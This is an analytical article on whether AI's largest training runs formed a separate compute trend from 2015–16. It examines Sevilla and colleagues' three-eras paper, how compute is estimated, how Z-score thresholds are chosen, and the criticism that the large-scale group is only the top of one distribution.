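# The large-scale era hypothesis: did AI's largest training runs form a separate trend from 2015–16?

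## How training compute is estimated and how trends are fitted to it

The large-scale era hypothesis is the proposal that the biggest training runs in artificial intelligence began to follow a separate trend around 2015–16. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) put it forward in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* after plotting how much computation went into 123 notable systems, and they dated the split to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Other possibilities are that there was only a wide spread of projects with some very large ones at the top, or a single fast rise that later slowed. Which interpretation fits best depends a good deal on how one measures computation and fits trends to the data.

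### Counting the operations

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an answer. Training sets these parameters. For each example, the computer runs the input through the network (the forward pass), works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run that produced the finished system. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

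Developers often leave a model's total training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it, using one of two methods. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, applied both to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people consider the start of the deep learning boom.

The more exact way is to count operations from the design of the network. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, so the formula is:

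training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × passes over the data

To process one image, AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion operations. Training takes three times as many, or 4.5 billion per image. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times, so the total is a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

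The other way is to look at the hardware:

training compute ≈ chip time × peak speed of the chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because few workloads divide up perfectly. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, that comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost the same answer.

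Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, based on a handful of systems for which they could use both methods. The two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, the research organisation that now maintains the dataset. This is only partly reassuring, because both methods can be used only on well-documented systems, and the guessing happens with the others. The researchers often assumed a utilisation of 10% and often had to guess the chip from the year of publication, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a plain-language summary of the paper. OpenAI usually assumed 33%, and switching from 10% to 33% more than triples an estimate. Epoch AI has since become more cautious. Under the rules in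 its *Estimation* documentation, a "confident" entry may be off by a factor of three in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one, such as GPT-4, by a factor of about 31.

Even so, errors of this kind could hardly produce the disputed gap. Researchers measure differences in compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A factor of two is about 0.3 OOMs, while Sevilla and colleagues claim a gap of between one and three OOMs. A bad guess about utilisation might move a single system across a boundary or change the slope of a line fitted to 16 points. But the guesses would all have to be badly wrong in the same direction to raise the estimates for a whole group of systems by two OOMs, or a hundredfold.

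All these figures exclude trial runs, failed runs and the search for good settings, mostly because developers seldom report them. Epoch AI adds that reproducing a system requires only the training of the final design. Its later breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing also excludes experimental runs from the cost of a released model. This exclusion does not distort trends if the final run takes a roughly steady share of a project's compute, but outsiders cannot check whether it did between 2010 and 2022.

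### From a scatter of points to a growth rate

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times more. On an ordinary graph tall enough to show Grok 4, nearly every other model, including AlexNet, would lie along the bottom. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each evenly spaced mark is ten times the one below it. Growth by a constant factor each year then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

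A log-linear fit is the straight line that passes closest to the points on such a graph:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year and doubles every 3.61/b months, where 3.61 is 12 × log₁₀(2). The yearly factor can also be calculated directly from the doubling time. For example, a doubling time of 5.7 months means 2.1 doublings a year, so compute grows by a factor of 2^2.1, or about 4.3, each year.

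| Doubling time | OOMs a year | Yearly factor | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5x | Selected large runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) |
| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3x | Systems outside the very large group, 2010 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 9.9 months | 0.36 | 2.3x | The very large group, late 2015 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 21.3 months | 0.17 | 1.5x | All systems, 1952 to 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) |

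Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over six years, compute grows about 6,300-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, but about 155-fold if it doubles every 9.9 months. Rounding therefore matters too. Sevilla and colleagues give the two slopes as 0.6 and 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which imply doubling times of six and nine months, so their reported doubling times are safer to compare.

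Analysts may also let the line change slope at some date (a kink) or jump to a new level (a discontinuity). Either change counts as a break. Allowing a break never worsens the fit to past data, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence that one took place.

Sevilla and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how much the fitted slope would vary with a somewhat different set of systems. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing one, so that some systems appear more than once and others drop out, and fit the line again. They repeat this 1,000 times, each time also multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two to allow for measurement error. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For the doubling time, this interval is 4.3 to 9.0 months for the 72 systems outside the very large group and 7.7 to 17.1 months for the 16 very large ones, so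 the two overlap slightly.

The interval accounts for chance variation and independent errors, but little else. If the researchers misjudged utilisation in the same direction for all the big runs, or if the list is missing certain kinds of project, all 1,000 resamples have the same flaw. They also all depend on the same decision about which systems to call very large.

That decision involves a Z-score, which measures how unusual a system is for its time. It is the logarithm of the system's compute minus the average for systems published around the same date, divided by their standard deviation. If the systems of some period average 10¹⁹ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, a run of 10²² FLOP is three OOMs above the average and has a Z-score of 2. Sevilla and colleagues give the date window as 1.5 years on either side in their text and as two years in a table. They labelled systems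 "large-scale" if they scored 0.76 or more, a threshold they chose after picking the group by eye. Epoch AI now uses the same label for any model above 10²³ FLOP, regardless of when it was published.

A system's Z-score depends on which other systems it is compared with. Adding a few dozen low-compute academic models from the same years lowers the average, which makes every large run look more exceptional. Some systems will also score high in any varied group, whether or not they belong to a separate class.

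### Which systems get into the data

Nobody has a list of every training run, so Sevilla and colleagues collected "milestone" systems, meaning those with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the best earlier results, or deployment in a notable context. For systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations, they used their own judgement. They drew candidates from literature reviews, earlier datasets, the most cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals.

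The database has since grown a great deal, to 3,545 models as of June 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Only 215 of them date from before 2010, and coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. A model now also counts as notable if its training cost at least one million dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. This rule may bias later samples of notable models towards large runs. Coverage is less complete below the frontier. In its projections of model numbers, Epoch AI warns that for a threshold such as 10²³ FLOP the true count of published models could easily be four times higher.

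Sevilla and colleagues expected that a fuller list would mostly add less-cited papers that used little compute. These would lower the fitted line. They would also change its slope, because recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so the additions would not be spread evenly across years. The list also misses some large training runs, because companies do not publish everything they train. In principle, a sample like this could show an empty range of compute where models actually exist, if large projects were included because of publicity, small ones because of clever ideas, and mid-sized ones not at all.

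There is also no single growth rate for "AI training compute", because the rate depends on which systems are selected. If everyone's runs grow fourfold each year, and one company once trains a system with a thousand times more compute than anyone else, the record then stands for about five years while the average rises a thousandfold. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting lines to record-setting systems because outliers are likely to dominate the fits.

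Epoch AI prefers to track frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when released, partly because a single outlier affects a top ten less. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, an update with data to May 2024, estimates growth since 2010 at 4.1x a year for notable models and 5.3x for frontier models. Notable language models grew faster, at 9.5x a year from June 2017, apparently because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. The gap between the rates for notable and frontier models was wider in the earlier years, at 3.2x and 6.9x with data only up to June 2020. Taken at face value, those earlier rates widen the distance between the top and the middle of the field by a factor of about two every year, so a large gap can develop without a sudden break at any particular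 date.

### A record that stopped moving

For OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez chose only systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate, about 15 in all. Compute in these training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law (a rule of thumb for progress in chips), would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

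OpenAI thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. In an outside analysis, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated that the largest technology companies could pay for growth at this rate for about another 3.5 to 4.5 years, enough for the largest run to grow several thousandfold.

The largest training runs grew little in the few years after AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, used more compute than any other system that year, but only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. But when Sevilla and colleagues set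 aside the very large systems, they found that the compute used by the rest kept doubling about every six months after 2016, at about the same rate as before.

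## The view that a separate class of very large runs began with AlphaGo

Sevilla and colleagues took that steady growth as a sign that two trends were running side by side. On their account, most developers kept training somewhat larger systems each year, as they had since about 2010. From late 2015, a few large companies also trained flagship systems on a much greater scale, beginning with AlphaGo and later including GPT-3. The researchers named the period from then on the Large-Scale Era. It follows the Pre Deep Learning Era, which lasted until about 2010, and the Deep Learning Era, whose trend continues among ordinary systems.

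Four claims support this picture. Ordinary systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2016. The record for the largest run jumped around September 2015. Two trends describe the years from 2012 to 2022 better than one does. And companies began to spend much more on some projects than their earlier budgets suggested. The spending claim matters most to whether the large runs were a separate class, because compute data could show a gap without explaining it.

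### Choosing the systems

The milestone systems date from 1952 to early 2022, and there are about three times as many as in earlier collections. Each system had to be notable, involve learning, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. Only 19 of the systems used to fit the trends date from before 2010. Among the later ones, 36 work with language, 25 work with images and 13 play games.

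The researchers first removed five systems that used unusually little compute, meaning more than two standard deviations below the average for their time. Such systems often came from new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. The researchers kept unusually large systems because they were interested in work that pushed the limits.

Next they separated out the very large systems, first by eye and then with the Z-score threshold of 0.76. If compute varies among contemporary systems with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, as in the earlier example, a large-scale system must be 1.14 OOMs above the average, which is about 14 times the typical compute. When Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on the web forum LessWrong, Sevilla told a critic that the method was half intuition and half convenience.

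The threshold makes the selection repeatable, but it is not independent evidence that the selected systems belong together, because the researchers set it to match a selection they had already made. They also applied it only to the later years, so a system trained with far more compute than its contemporaries counts towards the ordinary trend in 2012 but not in 2018.

The size of the group also varies within the paper. The main summary has 72 regular-scale systems and 16 large-scale ones. The fits for 2016 to 2022 use 60 and 19, and a comparison of thresholds uses 63 and 20 for the same years and cutoff. The paper does not reconcile these counts. They make little difference to the result, since the doubling time of the large-scale group is 9.9, 10.7 or 10.3 months, but anyone comparing two figures from the paper should check that both come from the same sample.

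### The size of the gap

The most useful fits for this question are those that divide the data at 2016:

| Systems | Number | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2010 to 2016 | 20 | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 (3.9 to 8.5) | 0.55 |
| Regular-scale, 2016 to 2022 | 60 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²² | 5.9 (4.4 to 7.9) | 0.48 |
| Large-scale, 2016 to 2022 | 19 | 4 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ | 10.7 (7.9 to 25.6) | 0.66 |
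| All, 2016 to 2022 | 79 | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² | 6.7 (4.9 to 10.0) | 0.33 |

R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the fitted line accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

At the start of the later period, the large-scale line is at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the regular-scale line is at 3 × 10¹⁸, so a typical large run is about 1,300 times (3.1 OOMs) the size of an ordinary one. Six years later, in early 2022, the lines are at 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², and the ratio has fallen to 30 (1.5 OOMs).

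This narrowing probably explains why Sevilla and colleagues give different figures for the gap. They write in the abstract that the large models needed 10 to 100 times more compute, but put the difference at two orders of magnitude in the main text and say in the conclusion that the new trend started two to three orders of magnitude above the old one. The figure in the conclusion is about right for the beginning of the period, and the one in the abstract for the end. The technology news site InfoQ (2022) reported a current gap of one or two orders of magnitude, which also matches the end.

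If both lines had continued at the fitted rates, they would have met around mid-2027. But the data do not establish that they were converging, because a doubling time of 7.9 months lies at the edge of both intervals, and if both groups had doubled at that pace, the gap would never have closed. The researchers write in one place that the large-scale trend grew at a similar rate to the ordinary one, and in another that it grew more slowly. So the hypothesis leaves open whether the largest projects stay far above the rest or ordinary projects gradually catch up.

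### Ordinary growth before and after 2016

Compute doubled every 5.3 months among all systems from 2010 to 2016, and every 5.9 months among regular-scale systems afterwards. The intervals are too wide to distinguish these rates. The later regular-scale trend line also begins where the earlier line ends, at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues treat this continuity as one reason to believe that the large-scale trend is separate. If the whole field had moved to bigger budgets in 2016, the compute used by regular-scale systems should have risen above the earlier trend. It did not, so the change seems to have affected only some projects.

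The two fits are not quite comparable, because the earlier one includes every system, while the later one leaves out the largest. This difference helps the researchers' case. The large-scale systems make up about a quarter of those published from 2016 on, and removing the top quarter of any group lowers its average. If nothing had changed in 2016, the line fitted without them should have started below the point where the earlier line ended. Instead it started level with that point, and the line for all 79 systems started about three times higher. One would expect this if a new group of larger systems had appeared while the rest of the field was unchanged.

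But a factor of three is only half an order of magnitude, and the earlier line is based on 20 scattered systems. A slightly different list of milestones could easily create or remove a difference of that size.

Growth was also fairly similar across most fields. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision, every 4.8 months in language, and every 6.8 months in a mixed group that includes speech, driving and robotics, so the steady rise does not come from a single branch of research. The exception was games, where the researchers found no consistent trend among 13 systems, and the estimated range of growth rates was wide enough to include shrinking compute. AlphaGo, the proposed starting point of the Large-Scale Era, comes from this field. The researchers fitted one line per field to large and ordinary systems together, so these results cannot show whether language or vision split into two trends.

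### The jump in the record

Sevilla and colleagues also looked only at record-setting systems, those trained with more compute than any released before them. In a line fitted to seven such systems from 2009 to 2016, training compute doubles every 7.2 months, rising from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The line for the following years starts between 1 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, depending on which versions of AlphaGo are included in the fit. At the earlier pace, this 300- to 1,300-fold jump would have taken five to six years. The researchers date the jump to around September 2015.

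The exact size of the jump is uncertain. At the fitted rate, growth would cover the earlier line's whole range in only about three and a half years, so that line probably ends well before 2015. Some of the difference between the two lines would then be ordinary growth in the gap between them. But a year or two of growth at that rate accounts for a factor of ten at most, so there is still a large jump to explain.

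After the jump, the record grew at about its old pace if we exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of the program. This looks like a discontinuity, meaning a change in level without a change in slope.

The record is less useful for showing that a class of systems appeared. One unusually large project is enough to raise it, so a jump shows only that at least one developer did something new in 2015. To show that others followed, the researchers need more systems near the new level, and the other members of the large-scale group are those systems.

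The number of parameters in language models also gives this view some support. In earlier work, which the 2022 paper cites, Sevilla and two colleagues found that parameter counts generally doubled every 18 to 24 months, but that the doubling time for language models fell to between four and eight months at some point from 2016 to 2018. This measure of scale therefore changed at roughly the right time, but the change was in its growth rate, and it may have come as much as two years after AlphaGo.

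### Two trends as an explanation of the fast rise and the stall

OpenAI found very fast growth, while Lyzhov found almost none. Sevilla and colleagues argue that both used few systems and assumed a single trend, at a time when the second trend was too new to detect.

Training compute grew 300,000-fold, or 5.5 OOMs, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate of ordinary systems, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, it would have grown by only 3.2 OOMs over those five years. If the largest runs formed a separate class, the other 2.3 OOMs, a factor of nearly 200, would be the step from the lower trend line to the upper one. A single straight line through both groups spreads this step over five years, which makes it look like very fast growth.

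The two-trend account also explains how the record could almost stall while most large runs kept growing. AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, when the fitted line for large-scale systems was at about 2 × 10²². With a doubling time of 10.7 months, a typical large-scale system would take about three years to close this tenfold gap. GPT-3 overtook AlphaGo Zero after 31 months.

In a comment on the forum post he wrote with colleagues, Sevilla accepted that it was not entirely unreasonable to see a single trend that rose quickly until 2017 and then slowed. He preferred two trends because he thought a single one explained the sudden jumps around 2016 less well.

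Sevilla and colleagues write that two trends seem to predict developments after 2017 better than one, but they drew their trend lines in 2022 with those developments already in the data. Their account therefore explains the developments after the fact, which makes it harder to judge how much better two trends fit. A real test would need systems released later.

The data seem to fit trend lines better when the two groups are separated. A single line accounts for 33% of the variation among systems from 2016 to 2022, while the separate lines account for 48% and 66% within their own groups. But some of this improvement would appear even if the groups did not differ in kind, because splitting any scattered set of points into a high group and a low group leaves less scatter around each line.

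The researchers also acknowledge that they do not need two trends to explain why their doubling time is longer than OpenAI's. Their data cover a longer period, which would be enough to explain the difference.

### Company budgets

Chips improve too gradually to raise training compute several hundredfold all at once. Sevilla and colleagues note, in a summary written by Heim, that the performance of the fastest supercomputer grew only about 245-fold over the 12 years in which training compute grew about 50 million-fold. A sudden jump must come mostly from using many more chips or running them for much longer, both of which cost money.

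Sevilla and colleagues propose that from 2016 companies were willing to spend more on certain flagship models than earlier trends would have predicted. They cite outside estimates, which they call rough, of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. They suggest that the companies may have gained publicity or revenue in return. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, attracted a great deal of media attention, and OpenAI charges customers to use GPT-3.

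If this is right, flagship runs differ from ordinary ones in purpose as well as size. A research group trains a model large enough to support a paper, whereas a company seeking publicity or a product may be willing to spend as much as the result is worth to it. These different ways of setting budgets could produce two trends even if everyone used the same chips and methods.

The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Sevilla and colleagues point out in Heim's summary that every system to set a compute record since 2015 has come from industry. But companies such as Google and Microsoft also trained systems below the large-scale threshold, so company ownership alone does not define the class. The hypothesis depends heavily on companies' intentions, and Sevilla and colleagues admit that without inside knowledge they could not tell whether the flagship projects continued an existing trend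 or were categorically different. They also say AlphaGo may have been a unique project because of the milestone at stake.

### Why the largest runs might have grown more slowly

The slow growth of the large-scale group is somewhat puzzling. If wealthy companies had just discovered that scale was worth paying for, one might expect their runs to grow faster than everyone else's. Sevilla and colleagues offer four possible explanations for why they did not.

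One possible explanation is the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Graphics processors sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price in 2021, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply the A100, one of its best chips for AI. But the shortage began about four years after the large-scale trend did, so it can explain only the end of the period.

Engineering difficulty was a factor throughout the period. When a network is too large for one chip, developers have to divide its layers among many chips and keep the chips working together, which often takes a dedicated team. Mistakes at this scale are also expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, but retraining the model would have cost too much. A company might reasonably want more experience with runs of one size before trying one ten times larger.

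Budgets may also have reached a ceiling. OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud computing credit from Microsoft. If this was its entire computing budget, no run could cost more than that. If the credit also had to pay for many experiments, the amount left for a single run might not have been far above what the largest runs already cost. This explanation fits well with a sudden jump in spending, because a company that multiplies its budget several hundredfold at once has less room to increase it over the following years.

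Finally, companies may have trained large models without publishing them. In that case, the slowdown would reflect which models were published, and the true trend could have been faster.

The researchers add that the slowdown may be noise. With only 19 systems, the interval for the doubling time runs from 7.9 to 25.6 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 190-fold at the fast end of this range and about fivefold at the slow end. The central estimate of 10.7 months gives about 50-fold growth, compared with more than 1,000-fold at the rate of ordinary systems. Forecasters in 2022 who accepted the large-scale trend could therefore say very little about how quickly the largest runs would grow.

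### How confident the researchers were

In the abstract of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues state without qualification that a new trend emerged in late 2015. But elsewhere they describe the three eras as a tentative way to frame the data, label the large-scale group a "possible new trend" under one of their graphs, and write that there is room for alternative interpretations. In the conclusion they say they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models.

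Sevilla and colleagues express the same doubts in their plain-language summary, where they call the three eras one of the paper's more speculative contributions and ask how anyone can be sure that the large-scale trend is not just noise. They answer that the trend changes little when they move the threshold, but that it is hard to be certain without more data. They still thought the scheme useful because it connected the growth in compute with the shift towards major projects at organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

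They considered this view the better of two explanations for a small, uneven dataset. Sevilla told the critic on LessWrong that it was reasonable to be suspicious of the distinction, but that he stood by it.

### Later use of the three eras

The three-era scheme spread more easily than the doubts about it. In March 2022, for example, InfoQ listed the eras as a finding without mentioning that the researchers lacked confidence in the split.

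Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) adopted the Large-Scale Era in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, dividing deep learning into a "liftoff" from 2010 to 2016 and a "Large Scale Era" from 2016 to the present. They base the date on a quantitative analysis that appears to be the work of Sevilla and colleagues. They also cite the success after 2017 of very large Transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models, and of the game-playing systems from AlphaGo to MuZero.

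Leech and colleagues use the name for a somewhat different idea. Sevilla and colleagues describe a large-scale trend running above an ordinary trend that continues, whereas Leech and colleagues describe one period giving way to another, with the later period distinguished by the success of scaling in general. Their version could describe the history of AI well even if the largest runs never formed a separate group. They also do not test for the split in the compute data, so their use of the name adds no new evidence for it.

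In its 2024 update, Epoch AI switched to tracking the ten largest models. It explained that it had chosen the old threshold to match its intuition about which models were at the frontier, and that the new definition matched that intuition better. But there are always ten largest models, whether or not a gap separates them from the rest, so the new definition doesn't settle whether a separate class began in 2015.

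## The view that the class is the upper end of a single spread

Stella Biderman, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong as StellaAthena, made much the same point about the original label in February 2022. In a comment on the post announcing the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, she called the distinction suspicious because they seemed to have taken a handful of the most expensive models of each year and given them a different name. She asked why the large-scale group didn't include Microsoft's language model Turing NLG, GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI, or Google's GShard and Switch. The two Google models had enormous numbers of parameters but used only some of them for each input. She asked whether the four models were left out just because none of them was the largest of its year.

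On this view, all projects belong to a single population whose compute varies widely around a rising average. Some projects lie far above that average in any year, and AlphaGo and GPT-3 are extreme cases of this. Another commenter, A Ray, thought the researchers had done at least some work to separate the eras, but agreed with Biderman that her four examples fitted better in the large-scale group.

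### The disputed systems

Sevilla named 13 systems that one could reasonably put on either side of the line, in the same reply in which he called the selection "half intuition and half convenience". Seven work with language (Megatron-LM, T5-3B, Turing NLG, GShard, Switch, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA) and two with images (iGPT-XL and DALL-E). The others are the poker program Libratus, OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, the protein model ProtT5-XXL, and NASv3, a system for designing neural networks. The list includes all of Biderman's examples except GPT-J.

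The list of borderline cases is more than half as long as the group itself, which has about 20 members. If large-scale systems stood well clear of the others, there should be few such cases. But Sevilla's argument rested on company budgets and did not require a gap between the groups, because projects with a different purpose could overlap in size with ordinary ones.

He also conceded that the researchers should arguably have been more open about the effect of choosing another threshold. They soon added a comparison to the paper.

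### Moving the threshold

For the comparison, Sevilla and colleagues divided the systems from 2016 to 2022 at three different Z-scores and fitted a line to each part:

| Z-score threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Other systems | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 (7.6 to 21.9) | 63 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 (7.8 to 19.5) | 57 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.6) |
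| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 (8.3 to 22.1) | 51 | 6.7 (4.9 to 9.9) |

The growth rates barely change even when the large-scale group expands by more than half, so the ten-month doubling time does not depend on a lucky choice of threshold. This does not resolve Biderman's concern, because the rates would also be stable if there were only one group.

One reason is that the three large-scale groups contain mostly the same systems, so their fitted lines are bound to look alike. Every system above 0.76 is also above 0.54, so the largest group's 32 systems include all 20 in the smallest.

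The other reason is that cutting a single spread in two produces groups with clearly different averages, even though there is only one population. The heights of adult men in one country have a standard deviation of around 7 cm. If we call the tallest 22% "tall", they are on average about 12 cm taller than everyone else. If we call the tallest half "tall", the difference is still about 11 cm. And if the whole population grew taller by a centimetre each decade, with the same variation around the average, the tall group would also gain a centimetre each decade, whether we had called 22% or half of them tall.

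So both sides should expect a stable growth rate. Telling the two views apart requires looking at the size of the groups, the distance between them, and the number of systems near the boundary.

### One bell curve, cut in two

The following approximate calculation is this report's own, not Biderman's or Sevilla's. Suppose the logarithm of compute, measured relative to the trend at the time, follows a single normal distribution, and we cut that distribution 0.76 standard deviations above the mean.

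About 22% of a bell curve lies above that point, and in the paper's comparison 20 of 83 systems (24%) do. On a bell curve, the systems above that point would average 1.34 standard deviations above the overall average and those below it would average 0.38 below that average, a difference of 1.72 standard deviations.

To convert this into compute, we need the size of a standard deviation. We can infer it from the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all 79 systems from 2016 to early 2022:

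- A doubling time of 6.7 months is 0.54 OOMs a year, or about 3.3 OOMs over the whole period.
- If the publication dates are evenly spread, growth along the line gives the systems a standard deviation of 3.3/√12, or 0.95 OOMs.
- The line accounts for 33% of the variance (R² = 0.33). The scatter around it accounts for the other 67%, so its standard deviation is 0.95 × √(0.67/0.33), or about 1.35 OOMs.

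A single bell curve would therefore put the two parts about 2.3 OOMs apart (1.72 × 1.35). Halfway through the period, the paper's lines for large-scale and regular-scale systems are at about 5 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They differ by a factor of about 200, which is also 2.3 OOMs.

The inputs are too rough for the close match to mean much. If we take the growth from the rounded endpoints of the fitted line instead of from the doubling time, the spread comes to 1.5 OOMs and the expected gap to 2.6. If more of the systems date from the later years, as seems likely, both figures shrink. Still, two tight clusters would have produced a larger gap. With 22% of the systems in the upper cluster, the same overall spread would put the clusters 2.4 standard deviations apart, or 3.2 OOMs. The actual gap is much closer to what one bell curve would produce, though two loose, overlapping clusters could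 also produce it.

The calculation works about as well for the gap at the other two thresholds, but less well for the number of systems:

| Z-score threshold | Systems above it in the paper | Systems above it on one bell curve | Gap between midpoints in the paper (OOMs) | Gap on one bell curve (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 22.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 24.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

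(The first gap is 2.4 and not 2.3 because the paper's threshold comparison has slightly different counts from its main fits.)

### A crowded boundary

If two distinct groups met at a Z-score of 0.76, we would expect few systems just above or below that score. The threshold comparison lets us check part of this region. Of the 83 systems, 12 fall between 0.54 and 0.76, where a single bell curve would have about 6 and two well-separated groups would have fewer.

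This crowding counts against a gap at the boundary that Sevilla and colleagues chose. But it doesn't fit a single bell curve very well either, which would put 12 or more systems there only about one time in 70. Sevilla and colleagues presented 0.54 as another reasonable threshold, and they may have picked it to include systems they already considered borderline. A band drawn around a known cluster will look crowded.

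There may also be two groups with the boundary between them drawn in the wrong place. The extra systems just below it would then belong to the upper group, as Biderman thought some of them did. Two groups also need not leave a visible dip between them. If they are equally large and equally spread out, the combined distribution has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

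There are too few systems for either count to show whether the largest ones form a separate group. The 20 systems above the main threshold are close to the 18.6 expected from a single spread, but anything from about 11 to 26 would be unsurprising, and many two-group distributions would also give a count in that range. The excess at the boundary is six systems, and it could disappear if half a dozen estimates were slightly wrong.

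### A different sample

Biderman also objected that much research, including work aimed at smaller models, was missing from the data. She thought that with a slightly different sample of papers she could reach wildly different conclusions. Sevilla answered that a complete survey was not feasible and that he and his colleagues had varied which papers they excluded, with little effect on their conclusions.

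Both of them may be right, because the sample affects the group's membership more than its growth rate. Suppose the researchers had found another 20 small systems from the same years, each two OOMs below the average. The average would fall and the spread would widen a little, so a system would need to be only about 0.7 OOMs above the old average to count as large-scale, instead of 1.0. That is almost the same as lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54, and about 12 more systems would join the group. The doubling time would hardly change, as the researchers' own comparison suggests. But it is hard to regard a class as natural if it grows by more than half when someone adds a few small academic models to the sample.

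Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) faced the same difficulty when choosing models for *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They compared four ways of selecting frontier models and preferred taking the ten largest at any given time, because methods based on quantiles, or on distance from the historical trend, depend on which non-frontier models happen to be in the database. The number of small models in the database doesn't affect which ten are largest.

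### What a single spread leaves unexplained

The biggest problem for the single-spread view is that the two groups grew at different rates. If the field's average rises and the spread around it stays the same, the top should rise in parallel with the rest. Instead, the gap between the two fitted lines narrowed from 3.1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the figure of 2.3 is the midpoint of that decline.

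A defender of the single spread could reply that the spread narrowed. To match the fitted lines, its standard deviation would have had to fall from about 1.8 OOMs in 2016 to about 0.9 in early 2022. This could have happened if, for example, the field gradually settled on a few similar kinds of model, but it is an extra assumption. The AlphaGo systems near the beginning of the period also raise the early end of the upper line, which flattens its slope. Since the intervals for the two growth rates touch, the difference could be partly or wholly due to chance.

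The selection rule may also have played a part. Cottier and colleagues compared four methods, and three gave similar results. The fourth selected models by their distance above the overall compute trend and produced a flatter trend in costs. They explained that this method sets an artificially flat threshold that excludes many of the earlier models. Their rule measured distance from a long-run trend, whereas the Z-score compares a system with others from around the same time, so the effect need not carry over in full. But it shows that slow growth among selected systems can come partly from the selection rule.

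The large-scale group is also somewhat tighter than the upper end of a single spread should be. The top 22% of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.35 OOMs has a standard deviation of about 0.65 OOMs. The scatter around the paper's large-scale line, calculated as before, is between 0.4 and 0.5 OOMs. With 19 systems, this is weak evidence that the group is real.

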